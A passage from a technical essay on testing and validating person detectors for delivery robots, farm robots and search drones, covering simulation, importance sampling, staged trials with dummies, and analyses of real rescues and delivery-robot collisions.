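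A larger version of YOLOv5 had higher average precision but still failed at short distances. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the failures to its processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image. That explanation seems doubtful, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

### Choosing the test cases

Simulators can produce far more scenes than testers can run. One approach is to choose scenes that together include every pair of values from different conditions, such as "night" with "child". Six conditions with three values each have 729 combinations but only 135 such pairs. Each scene covers 15 pairs, and about a dozen well-chosen scenes cover them all. This method finds failures that need two conditions at once, but it can miss those that need three.

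Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) checked a set of railway images and found 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), counting a pair as covered if it appeared in even one image. The weather labels didn't include fog. When they added synthetic fog, the score of a network that marks the track fell from 58% to 44%.

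Testers can instead start from a suspected defect and look for cases that would reveal it. The CV-HAZOP method gives them ideas by combining words such as "more" with properties such as "light intensity", which suggests overexposed objects. Sahu and Carlan suspected that snow would impair a network that recognises stop signs. Its miss rate rose from 3.3% to 32.6% when they added snow to the images. They consider such a rise a sign of a good test set, because its purpose is to find weaknesses. The miss rate reached 98.3% on images altered to produce unusual activity inside the network, but a camera may never record such images.

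The third approach is to let a program search for failures. Bennaceur and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules listing the people, surroundings and movements that a scene may contain. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The program generates a group of scenes that follow the grammar.
2. The simulator runs each scene.
3. Scenes that end in a collision, late braking or needless braking receive high scores.
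4. The program changes and recombines the high-scoring scenes to make the next group.

Someone must then judge which failures fall outside the operating conditions, such as those in extreme fog, and remove them. The machine must not run in any conditions excluded this way. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the detector is safe, because the grammar may not cover the dangerous case. Their grammar, for example, would need new rules to cover a person falling over.

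### From chosen hard cases to a failure rate

All three approaches select cases that are harder or rarer than those in everyday use. If a detector fails in 20% of them, its failure rate in use could be 2% or 0.02%, depending on how often such cases occur. A better search also finds more failures, so the test failure rate can rise even if the detector stays the same.

Testers can correct for their choices if they know how likely they were to pick each case. Pai's definition of the failure probability adds up P(x), the probability of meeting each input x in use, over the inputs that the network gets wrong. If testers pick inputs with a different probability Q(x), they can multiply and divide by it:

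P(failure) = sum, over all inputs x, of Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × w(x)

As before, w(x) is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one. In a test of n cases, the tester therefore counts each failure P(x)/Q(x) times instead of once and divides the total by n, a method called importance sampling.

Here is an invented test of 1,000 simulated encounters:

| Class | Share in use | Share of test | Weight | Misses | Misses × weight |
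|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 1 of 200 | 4.75 |
| Dusk | 4.5% | 30% | 0.15 | 12 of 300 | 1.80 |
| Child in fog | 0.5% | 50% | 0.01 | 200 of 500 | 2.00 |

The detector missed 213 people, or 21.3%. The weighted total is 8.55, which gives an estimated miss rate of 0.86% in use. More than half of this estimate comes from the single miss on a clear day. Without that miss, the estimate would be 0.38%, so the testers should do their next runs on clear days, even though fog produced 200 times as many misses. The 40% miss rate for children in fog still needs a separate limit.

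The correction works only if every case that occurs in use has some chance of being selected. If testers never pick a condition, it adds nothing to the total, as if the detector never failed in it. Q(x) is also rarely known for an automatic search, because each group of scenes depends on earlier results. The failures found by the search show developers what to fix, but an assessor who wants a failure rate needs a separate random sample.

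### Do simulated misses predict real ones?

Importance sampling corrects the mix of cases but not the images themselves. The most favourable evidence on the images comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They scored many networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both synthetically altered images and real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across the networks, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

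| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic changes reliably stand in for real ones overall, though not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further and uses the correlations to argue against the effort of collecting real images.

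That goes too far for an acceptance decision. A correlation shows whether networks that do well on one set also do well on the other. If every network scored exactly half as much in real fog as in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1, even though the synthetic scores were twice the real ones. Synthetic frost also predicted the results in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which suggests that the correlations partly reflect each network's general robustness. The weak result for night is expected, because the brightness change makes images lighter. Developers can reasonably use these tests to choose between models, but not to estimate a miss rate.

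*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests of automated driving. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a real failure, from false alarms, when a simulated failure doesn't happen in reality. Earlier work it cites found that only some failures in simulation recur on physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Only 61 of the 235 studies combined more than one kind of measure, such as image similarity and safety outcomes, so most can't show whether more realistic images make test results more accurate.

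A network can give similar outputs on real and synthetic images while relying on different parts of them. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real street images with synthetic copies of the same scenes. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift a network's output by a set amount. They mapped where the change had to be, which showed the areas the output depended on. Across ten image generators, close agreement between a network's outputs on the real and synthetic images was at best a weak sign that the maps agreed. The study tested networks that steer or mark road areas, so person detectors might behave differently.

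An assessor can reasonably judge a detector by its outputs alone on the scenes in the comparison, because a robot that stops for the right person has done its job. But simulators are meant to test scenes that nobody has recorded, and a detector that finds a simulated person by an odd shadow at their feet may miss a real person without that shadow.

### A paired test

Testers can check simulated images directly by staging real encounters, rebuilding each one in the simulator and running the same frozen detector on both. They have to match the person's position, pose and clothing, the light, the camera settings and the machine's path. To check altered photographs, they can photograph the same scene at noon and at dusk from a fixed camera, darken the noon image by the measured loss of light, and compare the detector's results on the darkened image and the real dusk image.

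Suppose a team runs 200 such pairs in difficult conditions:

| | Missed in reality | Found in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in simulation | 18 | 22 |
| Found in simulation | 12 | 148 |

The simulated miss rate is 20% and the real one 15%, so the simulator seems to overstate the miss rate slightly. However, it failed to reproduce 12 of the 30 real misses. Comparing only the two overall rates would not reveal these cases, so the team should report all four counts separately for each condition class. It should also check the 12 for a common cause, such as wet clothing that the simulator draws as dry.

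The counts also limit what further simulation can prove. Every real miss is either a miss in simulation too or a case of false confidence, so:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of false confidence

The team can estimate the first term very precisely from a million simulated encounters, but it can estimate the second only from pairs. Here, 12 of 200 pairs showed false confidence, or 6%. Even if a better simulator produced no false confidence in 299 independent pairs, the upper confidence bound on the second term would still be 1%. To support the pavement robot's limit of 1 miss in 20,000 this way, the team would need about 60,000 real encounters, as many as it would need without a simulator.

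## Staged trials with people and dummies

Testers can stage the real encounters they need to check a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen. They put a person or a dummy in a known place, run the machine, and record whether it detects the target, at what distance and after what delay, and whether it stops.

### The ARRNet detection test

Farm robots, like delivery robots, work outdoors near people, and several of their test procedures are public. The British project ARRNet gathers evidence for regulators and demonstrates compliance tests, according to Harper Adams University's *Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet)*. In 2025 it published three tests that a robot takes in order.

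The first test, ARRNet's *HRI: Off-line Detection and Tracking Tests* (2025), uses recorded images from a public collection. The robot's software must pass this test before the robot faces real people. Each project sets its own pass mark, and the procedure gives precision and recall of 0.9 as an example.

In the second test, ARRNet's *HRI: Live Detection Tests* (2025), the robot stands still beside or on a path 10 to 20 metres long. Each trial has four steps:

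1. The testers place a person, dummy or object at a set position and distance within the sensors' range, or move it across.
2. The robot signals any detection with a light or a sound.
3. The testers record whether it did so, and the time and distance.
4. They repeat the trial with a different distance, angle, light level, amount of cover or type of target.

The volunteers are adults in light, dark or high-visibility clothing. Some carry a tray or a box, and some may be partly hidden. An external observer marks each response as right or wrong, and the detection rate is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials. The test report gives this rate for each scenario and overall, but the procedure sets no pass mark.

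Using an observer saves work because nobody has to draw boxes, but the observer can't tell what triggered the light. Suppose a detector finds 75% of people, and something in the background sets off the light in 20% of trials, whether or not the detector finds the person. The observer would record a detection rate of 80%. Trials with nobody present, mixed in at random, would expose the false alarms, but ARRNet calls only for notes on false alarms.

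Even a small set of variations, such as three distances, three angles, two light levels, three sets of clothing and two amounts of cover, gives 108 combinations. At two minutes each, they take less than four hours, so a team could repeat the whole set with a different volunteer every half-day.

The permitted conditions are mild. The ground is firm and dry, the temperature is between 10 and 30 °C, and the light for cameras is between 100 and 1,000 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to an overcast day. A field in full sun can reach 100,000 lux, and a lit street at night may have about 10. A robot can therefore pass without being tested in low sun, rain or darkness.

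### The stopping test and its pass marks

In the third test, ARRNet's *Safety: Stopping and Collision Avoidance Tests* (2025), the robot moves at about 0.5 to 1 metre a second. A dummy, trolley or box is already in its path, or enters it five seconds before the robot arrives. The testers run each trial at least five times.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Detection | At least 95% of trials |
| Time from detection to control action | At most 0.5 seconds |
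| Clearance from the obstacle | At least 300 mm |
| Stopping point | Within 50 mm of the calculated point |
| Collisions | None |

Five trials are far too few to establish a detection rate of 95%. One miss lowers the measured rate to 80%, so the robot has to detect the target in all five trials, but a robot that misses one target in five on average would still pass 33% of the time. A robot that misses one target in 20 trials meets the 95% mark exactly, yet the upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 22%. Repeated runs towards the same dummy also give the network almost the same images, so testers learn more if they change the dummy's clothing and position between runs.

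The ban on collisions is stricter than the pass mark for detection, because a robot that fails to detect a dummy directly ahead will normally hit it unless another sensor triggers a stop.

Reaction time is counted from the moment of detection, so only the clearance rule limits how late a detection can be. A robot that moves at 1 metre a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the same braking rate as the pavement robot in the earlier example, needs 0.5 metres to react, 0.25 metres to brake and 0.3 metres of clearance. It could therefore pass even if it first detected the dummy from 1.05 metres away. At the pavement robot's speed of 2.2 metres a second, that distance would be 2.61 metres, so a pass at the lower speed is weak evidence that a robot would pass at the higher one. The five seconds' notice is also generous, since the pavement robot would take only about two seconds to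 reach someone who appeared from behind a van 4.5 metres ahead.

Real people take part only while the robot is stationary. This protects the volunteers, but no trial checks whether the robot detects a real person while it is moving, when there is vibration and motion blur. Testers could fill this gap by driving the robot past volunteers who stand to one side of its path behind a low barrier. The testers could then use the robot's log to find how far away it was when it confirmed each person.

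COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* checks that a farm robot stops and keeps a minimum distance from a stationary object or person. ISO's *Robotics* provides test methods for service robots to accompany ISO 13482. Each method includes apparatus, a procedure and pass criteria.

### Cylinders, cubes and pedestrian dummies

A test target is useful only if the detector responds to it as it would to a person. Many standard targets were designed when sensors reacted to any solid object.

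| Target | Size | What it represents | Where testers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cylinder | 70 mm across, 400 mm high | A leg | Driverless industrial trucks |
| Lying cylinder | 200 mm across, 600 mm long | A person on the ground | Driverless industrial trucks |
| Standing dummy | 1.6–1.8 m high, 0.4–0.6 m wide | An adult | ARRNet trials |
| Articulated adult dummy | 1.8 m high | A pedestrian with moving legs | Automatic braking tests for cars |
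| Child dummy | About 1.15 m high | A child of six or seven | Braking tests for cars; farm robots |

ISO's *Industrial trucks*, the standard for driverless trucks, includes tests for detecting people in the truck's path, with cylinders standing in for the people. It doesn't cover trucks meant for public places. Like the test pieces for light curtains, the cylinders are a sensible way to test a robot's laser scanner, which may be the part that protects people. They provide no evidence about how well its person detector works.

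*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) proposes virtual tests for railways using plain cubes 0.5 to 3 metres wide, and argues that learned classification of obstacles is not ready for licensing. On this view, a train's decision to brake should depend on whether something is on the track, not on what it is. That principle is good for avoiding collisions but does not help a search drone, whose task is to tell a casualty from a rock. Even the smallest cube is also about twice as high as an adult lying flat.

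Farm standards are moving from plain shapes towards dummies. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, compare test protocols from Japan and France. Both use a standard obstacle intended to represent a seated person. The Japanese tractor test places this obstacle in front of and behind the tractor and makes no distinction between people and other obstacles. The French ARPA protocols add a test with a heated child dummy. The dummy is placed standing, lying along the robot's path or lying across it, and the robot has to stop before touching it. This is the better test for a learned detector because standing and lying bodies look so different.

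Another ARPA test checks a stationary robot in a chamber that produces fog and rain. The testers first run the test without an obstacle to see whether the fog causes false alarms. They then use the standard obstacle, not the child dummy, so a robot could pass both tests without having to detect a person in fog. The standard behind these tests doesn't require a particular target either. The final draft of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* puts the test objects and example procedures in annexes that are for information only.

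Test methods for response robots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology use eye-chart symbols, such as a ring with a gap, which the operator has to read through the robot's camera. For drones, the symbols are at the bottom of buckets, so the pilot also has to line up the aircraft. These tests measure the camera's sharpness and the operator's skill, but not how often software finds a casualty.

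### Warm dummies and warm jackets

An unheated dummy soon reaches the temperature of the air, so a thermal camera may barely distinguish it from the ground. Heating the dummy makes it easier to detect but doesn't make it a realistic person. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) names a still-warm jacket left in the grass as the main issue with thermal obstacle detection. A detector that reacts to any warm patch would stop for both the heated dummy and the jacket. Testers can check for this by leaving warm jackets, and other objects of roughly human size, in some trials.

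Testers also have to choose the right temperature for a dummy. A dummy at 37 °C would be much too easy to detect, because clothing and cold skin make people look cooler than that to a thermal camera. In the Morecambe Bay trials described below, the camera recorded volunteers at about 10 to 23 °C.

The most direct check on any dummy is to compare it with people. *FieldSAFE* (2017) describes about two hours of recordings from a tractor mowing a Danish field that contained adult and child mannequins. In one session, four people also walked across the tractor's path, and at times sat or lay down. Testers could compare the two more closely by putting a dummy and then a volunteer in each position, in the same clothes, as in the paired test for simulated images. If a detector found 98% of the dummies but only 90% of the volunteers, trials with the dummy would understate its miss rate for people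 by a factor of five.

### Hidden people in an Austrian forest

Search trials can use real people more freely, because a drone that fails to detect a volunteer flies past. For *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests*, Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021) hid people under trees and flew a drone with a thermal camera about 35 metres above the ground. The drone took one image per metre along a 30-metre line, and its computer lined up the forest floor in the 30 images and averaged them. Because the camera had moved, each branch appeared in a different place in each aligned image and blurred away, while a person on the ground stayed in roughly the same place. A small detector running on the drone searched the combined image.

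On recordings from earlier flights, averaging about 30 images raised the detector's average precision to 93%, from 62% with single images. The new trials tested the whole system in flight.

| Flights | People present | People found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 along a fixed path | 34 | 30 | 1 |
| 9 with a path that the drone adapted | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| All 17 | 42 | 38 | 1 |

The drone found 90% of the 42 people. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 77.4% to 97.3%, so the drone might miss more than one person in five even if the 42 results were independent. They probably weren't fully independent, because all 17 flights took place within eight weeks in autumn 2020 and, according to the published coordinates, at only nine positions within about a kilometre of each other. Of two flights on the same day at the same position, one found all six people and the other found four of six.

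On the adaptive flights, the drone made a second pass at right angles to the first whenever the detector gave any spot a score of at least 5%. Finding all eight people doesn't by itself show that adaptive flights work better, because a drone that missed people at the same rate as on the fixed paths would still have had a 37% chance of finding them all. The scores from the individual flights are stronger evidence. With a single pass and the usual threshold of 10%, the drone would have missed two of the eight people and raised two false alerts.

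One of those two people may have been found by luck. Their score on the first pass was apparently zero, and a false detection seems to have triggered the second pass, when they were found.

The flight limits matter as much as the detection rate. The camera delivered one image a second, so the drone searched at 1 metre a second, and its battery lasted 15 to 20 minutes. The drone covered a strip about 30 metres wide, so it could search at most 3 or 4 hectares per battery. Searching a square kilometre would take around 30 to 40 flights, even without counting turns and the trip out. Schedl and colleagues report that early experiments suggest faster image capture could allow speeds of 4 to 10 metres a second, but the detection rate of 38 out of 42 applies to the slower speed.

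All the training and test flights took place between October and April, when bodies stand out from cold ground, and the pilots had to keep the drone in sight. The result therefore doesn't cover summer searches or long flights over remote forest.

### Thermal searches in Morecambe Bay

*Requirements and Limitations of Thermal Drones for Effective Search and Rescue* (Burke, McWhirter and colleagues, 2019) describes trials staged on the English coast on 29 September 2018. Volunteers from the local rescue team took up positions based on real incidents. One stood shoulder-deep in water, one lay in long marsh grass, and one lay between the rocks of a sea wall. Others hid in a gully, at the edge of a small wood and in the middle of it. The pilot and the people who examined the images knew only the volunteers' general area.

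The automatic method picked out the warmest 1% of pixels in each image and kept patches of about the right size for a person seen from that height. The team used this rule because it had too few recordings to train a model. The rule found the volunteers everywhere except in the woodland, but it also marked vehicle engines, warm roofs and rocks, which a person looking at the images could easily rule out. The trial is useful mainly as a baseline, since a learned detector should at least match a rule this simple.

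The people who examined the images by eye found everyone, even in the wood, but Burke and colleagues point out that knowing somebody was there helped them. On a real search, observers don't know whether anyone is there, and they may pay less attention after an hour of empty images. Trials should therefore include flights over ground where nobody is hiding, and the crew should not know which flights those are.

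The team also calculated how high the drone could fly and still detect a person. They assumed that a warm spot must cover at least 10 pixels to be recognised as a person. For an upright person seen from above, the limit was 199 metres if the person was 10 °C warmer than the ground, but 60 metres if the difference was 3 °C. These figures assume that the ground temperature varies by about 2 °C. If it varies by 3 °C, then by the team's calculation the drone can't detect a person who is only 3 °C warmer than the ground from any height.

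That calculation shows the main weakness of using volunteers, who were healthy and had not been outside for long. From 50 metres, most of those in the open were more than 8 °C warmer than their surroundings, but a casualty who has lain in wet clothes all night may be much closer to the temperature of the ground. A search team that set its flying height from the volunteers' results could fly too high to find the people in the greatest danger.

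### Teams with and without drones

Neither of these trials had a comparison group, so they can't show whether a drone finds more people than searchers on foot. Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Drone Efficacy Study*. They randomly assigned 52 rescue workers in Ireland and Wales to teams with or without a drone. The teams carried out 50 searches on four days, with an hour for each search. The drone maker DJI helped run the study.

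| | With a drone | Without a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 30 | 20 |
| Target found | 23 (77%) | 17 (85%) |
| Average time in 19 matched searches | 1,180 seconds | 1,371 seconds |

The teams with drones found the target less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The study reports a p-value of 0.45, although the corrected chi-squared test it names gives about 0.72. Researchers would need around 350 searches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The 50 searches also came from only 13 teams, so they contain less information than 50 independent searches would.

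The study's main result is that teams with drones were 191 seconds faster in successful searches. Comparing only successful searches can favour a team that fails in the difficult ones, because its slowest searches are left out of the average. Eyerman and colleagues say that the times varied too much to generalise.

People watched the video on screens and through goggles, so the study provides no evidence about person detectors. It lists image recognition among the technologies still to be developed. The target was an empty yellow and black rescue suit without a head, which participants said was hard to see in bright sun and looked different from a body. None of the teams brought a thermal camera, because the weather was too warm, and an empty suit would have given off no body heat anyway.

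The design is still the best model for an acceptance trial of a search drone. A detector with a recall of 90% may be worth little if a search team on foot would have found the same people sooner. Organisers should use volunteers or realistic heated dummies, and randomly assign teams to search with the detector on or off. They should also count the ground that each team correctly rules out. Participants in the 2018 trials noted that a drone could clear an area and free searchers to go elsewhere, but the teams received no credit for this.

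### Staging a drone's descent

Delivery drones need a different kind of trial, because a person can walk under the drone after it has checked the ground. A drone that descends from 30 metres at 2 metres a second takes 15 seconds to land, long enough for someone walking at 1.6 metres a second to cover 24 metres. If the dummy lies on the landing spot from the start, the trial tests only the first check. Testers can instead use a remotely controlled trolley to move the dummy into the landing area when the drone is at 20, 10 or 5 metres, and record the height at which the drone stops descending.

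Dummies from car tests may be unsuitable for testing drones because their makers designed them to resemble people to a car's sensors from the side, not to a camera above. Testers should therefore first compare the dummies with volunteers from above. They can do this safely by fixing the drone's camera and computer to a crane, so that no aircraft flies over the volunteers. The volunteers could hold umbrellas, push prams, bend over a flower bed or sit half under a porch roof.

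Some test descents need an empty landing spot with a garden chair, a toy or a coat on a washing line nearby. Without these descents, a drone that never lands would get a perfect score for avoiding people.

### People who don't know about the trial

Unlike the public, volunteers know that the robot is coming and walk at a steady pace along an agreed line. A passer-by may look at a phone, step back to take a picture of the robot or crouch to touch it, and a child may run alongside it. Testers can script some of this behaviour with adults and use child dummies for the rest. They can find behaviour missing from the script by having a person drive the robot through real streets, with the detector running but not controlling the robot, while observers note what to add to the next trials.

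Staged trials also can't easily provide enough encounters to test a strict limit. The 60,000 encounters needed for the pavement robot would take 250 eight-hour days at two minutes each, and would require thousands of different people in many places. Trials with a few dozen volunteers are better suited to finding common failures, measuring stopping distances and testing one rare class at a time, such as wheelchair users at dusk.

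## Searches, collisions and other records from machines in use

Machines in use encounter the people who are hardest to reproduce in staged trials, such as passers-by who have never heard of the robot and casualties who have lain outdoors for days. But the records of these encounters are patchy. People usually write a report only after a collision or a rescue, so missed detections that do no harm go unrecorded.

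### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on 10 April 2023 on a mountain trail in Nara, Japan. The local authorities ended their search after three days, and her family brought in private teams from the United States. The teams' drones took 128 photographs and 243 videos. Manzini and Murphy, of Texas A&M University, extracted two images from each second of video, which brought the total to 18,759 images.

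The researchers trained a detector on HERIDAL, a set of drone images from Mediterranean wilderness, and ran two versions of it. The first, prepared quickly to give the searchers some results, marked people in 1,522 images. The second had more training and marked people in 1,377. They looked at all the marked images and passed four to the search teams. None led to Wu-Murad, who was still missing when the study appeared.

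On HERIDAL's test images, the first version has a recall of 53.7%, and the second has a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 78.6%. The researchers calculated these figures only after the search had ended. Both recall figures use a threshold of 0.5, but the second version ran at 0.6 on the search images. Its recall at 0.6 was probably below 84% even on HERIDAL.

The detector often mistook bushes, rocks and branches for people, and occasionally made the same mistake with the coloured fringes that a lens produces near the edge of a photograph. It also regularly missed members of the search team, who were probably much easier to see than an injured hiker.

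Nearly all the marked images were useless, mainly because the search images had hardly any people in them and not necessarily because the detector produced more false alarms than on HERIDAL. HERIDAL's test set has 337 people in 101 images, or about three per image, so a precision of 78.6% corresponds to about 77 false boxes, or 0.76 per image. In the search, the detector drew boxes in only 7% of the images, perhaps because of the higher threshold. Precision measured on images where people are common is therefore a poor guide to an operator's workload.

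Nobody can calculate the detector's recall in the search, because the researchers did not count the searchers it missed and nobody knows whether Wu-Murad is in any of the images. In *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Manzini (2023) mapped the flights that had recorded positions and concluded that the drones had probably covered only a small part of the area. If she is in none of the images, even a perfect detector would have failed to find her.

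The failures to detect searchers still count, and the training images may explain them in several ways. People in the public search datasets often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open and hold drone controllers, while lost people are often muddy and tend to look for shelter. People in HERIDAL images are about 64 pixels across and seen from directly above, whereas the Nara flights varied in height, resolution and camera angle, and some passed below the treetops. The datasets also tend to leave out backpacks and loose clothing, or include them as examples of things to ignore, although a search team would want to know about both.

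The researchers tried a second method that needs no training and looks for unusual colours. It measures how far each pixel's colour is from the average for the image, relative to how much the colours vary. Almost every image contains some unusual pixels, so the researchers ignored clusters of fewer than 209 pixels and kept only images with one to four larger clusters. They passed on none of the 5,234 images that remained. The filter made the review manageable but could itself cause misses. It would discard an image that showed a casualty and four brightly coloured rocks, and ignore a visible patch of jacket smaller than about 14 by 14 pixels.

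For future searches, Murphy and Manzini recommend still photographs with recorded positions, taken straight down and preferably around midday. They also recommend that the drone cover the whole area automatically, at a height that makes people the same size as in the training images. These are, in effect, operating conditions for the detector. A team could not have met them in much of the Nara search area, because it consists of cliffs and dense forest. But a team that records where it met the conditions knows which ground it still has to search by other means.

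### A rescue in Poland and images from a police search

By 2023, Murphy and Manzini knew of only three real searches in which rescuers had used automated detection, one of which succeeded. In that search, a team in Poland used software called SARUAV to find a missing hiker who was upright, able to walk and in open country. Niedzielski and colleagues described the case in 2021 as the first successful rescue of a lost person with a human detection system. In another of the three searches, after floods on the Blanco River in Texas in 2015, detection software did not find the missing people, whom the water had probably carried one to three miles, covered in mud and tangled in debris.

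The Polish case shows that a detector can help save someone, but it provides little evidence about casualties who are lying down or hidden. Manzini and Murphy note that SARUAV's makers have not published details of its network or training data. With one success in three searches, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 1% to 91%, and even this range assumes that teams are equally likely to publish successes and failures.

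The drone maker DJI keeps a much longer list of rescues, and by 2023 it had credited drones with saving 1,002 people in 600 incidents. Most of those finds presumably depended on people watching a screen. The list also doesn't include searches in which a drone flew over a casualty and nobody noticed, so it can't give a success rate.

Nathan and colleagues published images from a police search in 2026, and Venkat and Anjali summarise the results. The aircraft flew about 300 metres above a forest. At that height, each pixel covers 4 centimetres of ground, so a person 50 centimetres wide at the shoulders is about 12 pixels across. A YOLOv12 detector failed. Programs that look for anomalies, such as unusual colours, had a precision below 3.5%, so more than 96% of their detections were false alarms that people would have to rule out.

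At 3.5% precision, someone has to check about 28 false marks for every correct one. That could be acceptable if a flight produces 50 marks, since an operator can look at 50 small pictures in a few minutes, but not if it produces 50,000. To judge whether the anomaly programs are useful, an assessor would also need their recall and the number of marks per square kilometre.

Rescue services could measure misses far better by rechecking their images after each search. Once searchers have found the casualty, they know where to look in the earlier images. If the casualty was in view and the detector drew no box, the detector missed them. Over many searches, these checks would produce a recall figure for real casualties, but it would exclude people who are never found, who are probably the hardest to detect.

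### Delivery robots in Chicago, Arizona and Tallinn

A detector's failure to spot a person is easier to notice when the machine drives into them, but most published accounts of delivery-robot accidents come from a company, a claimant or a bus operator with an interest in the outcome. The table separates details confirmed by footage or by both sides from those reported by only one side.

| Case | Confirmed | One side's account |
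|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 2017 | A robot and a car collided while the robot crossed on green; no injuries | Starship: the robot had detected the car |
| Tallinn, April 2020 | A robot and a turning bus collided; no injuries | Bus driver: the robot waited, then drove into the side of the bus |
| Chicago, autumn 2025 | Serve processed a claim from a man who said he had tripped over its robot | The man: he needed stitches; Serve: he had no visible marks |
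| Chicago, March 2026 | A Serve robot and a Coco robot each broke the glass of a bus shelter | Coco: its first collision with such a structure in over a million miles |
| Tallinn, October 2026 | A robot crossed in front of a bus, which hit it; passengers fell | Bus company: up to nine injured; Starship: the robot misread the signal |
| Arizona | A 73-year-old woman is suing Starship | The woman: a robot knocked her down and kept ramming her |

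Only the Arizona case involves a person whom a robot may have failed to detect. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions it briefly. The woman alleges that the robot rammed her repeatedly while she was trying to get up. If that is accurate, the detector may have failed to recognise someone on the ground, a pose that training images often lack. The robot may equally have detected her and driven on because of a planning fault. A court could find out by obtaining the robot's recordings.

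The Chicago trip shows that a robot can injure someone without a detection error. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, the man was hurrying to catch a bus. A robot that had detected him and stopped could still have been in his way.

There is more evidence of what happened at the shelters than of why. Security footage shows the Serve robot rolling straight into a side panel, and the city confirmed that both robots had touched the glass first. The city was still asking both companies about the circumstances. On video, a failure to detect the glass would look the same as a wrong map or a position error of half a metre.

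The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to failures in the robots' AI navigation systems. The summary is labelled "AI generated", and the page carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Nobody had established that a navigation failure caused the crashes, so anyone who counts causes from such entries would record an unconfirmed one.

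If Starship's account is right, the 2017 collision resulted from the robot's planning. In Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, a company manager said the sensors had detected the car, but the robot drove on because it had right of way. Three years later, a bus driver said in Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* that a robot had waited on the pavement until a third of his bus was round the corner, then driven into it. He said a company representative first called this impossible but accepted it after watching the recording. His account does not establish whether the robot failed to detect the side of the long vehicle or misjudged where the bus was going.

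An official investigation with access to the machine's data can separate these stages. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other object. It discarded her earlier movements each time, so it never predicted her path correctly, although a test that only counted bounding boxes could have scored her as detected.

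### The Tallinn red-light crossing

The collision of 26 October 2026 has the most detailed public record of these cases, but its cause remains uncertain. It happened at about six in the evening, in the dark. *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, attributes the claim that the robot had a red light to the municipal bus company, TLT. TLT also said that the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. Starship effectively conceded that the light was red when it explained that its robot had misread the signal.

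News outlets disagree about what the bus company's video shows. Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes the robot crossing in front of the bus without stopping. La Nación's *Un colectivo chocó con un robot repartidor y varios pasajeros resultaron heridos* reports that the robot braked twice and that the bus hit it after it had stopped for the second time. If the first account is right, the robot may not have detected the bus at all, but under the second it may have detected the bus and responded badly by stopping in its path.

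One of the causes that Starship named, the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, suggests a mistake that a colour test would not reveal. If the robot followed a green light meant for cars, it recognised the colour correctly but applied the wrong signal. Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, also said, according to Kaper, that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. In La Nación's version, its sensitivity to light was at fault. The first wording suggests a broken part, and the second a camera or program that works poorly in the dark. Aaviksoo said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that the improvements would be mainly in software, which fits the second version better.

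A misread signal also doesn't explain why the robot failed to give way to a bus. Estonian rules require a delivery robot to make sure a crossing is safe, so it should have waited for the bus even if it had misread the signal. Aaviksoo suggested that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot. That may mean it checked the road before the bus was in view, or failed to detect the bus.

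At the time of the 2017 collision, a robot with a green light would continue even when it had detected a car. Starship has not said whether its robots still followed a similar rule in 2026. If they did, a robot that misread the signal as green would also have continued despite detecting a car. The two seemingly independent protections would then have shared a cause of failure, which separate tests of the signal detector and the vehicle detector would not have revealed.

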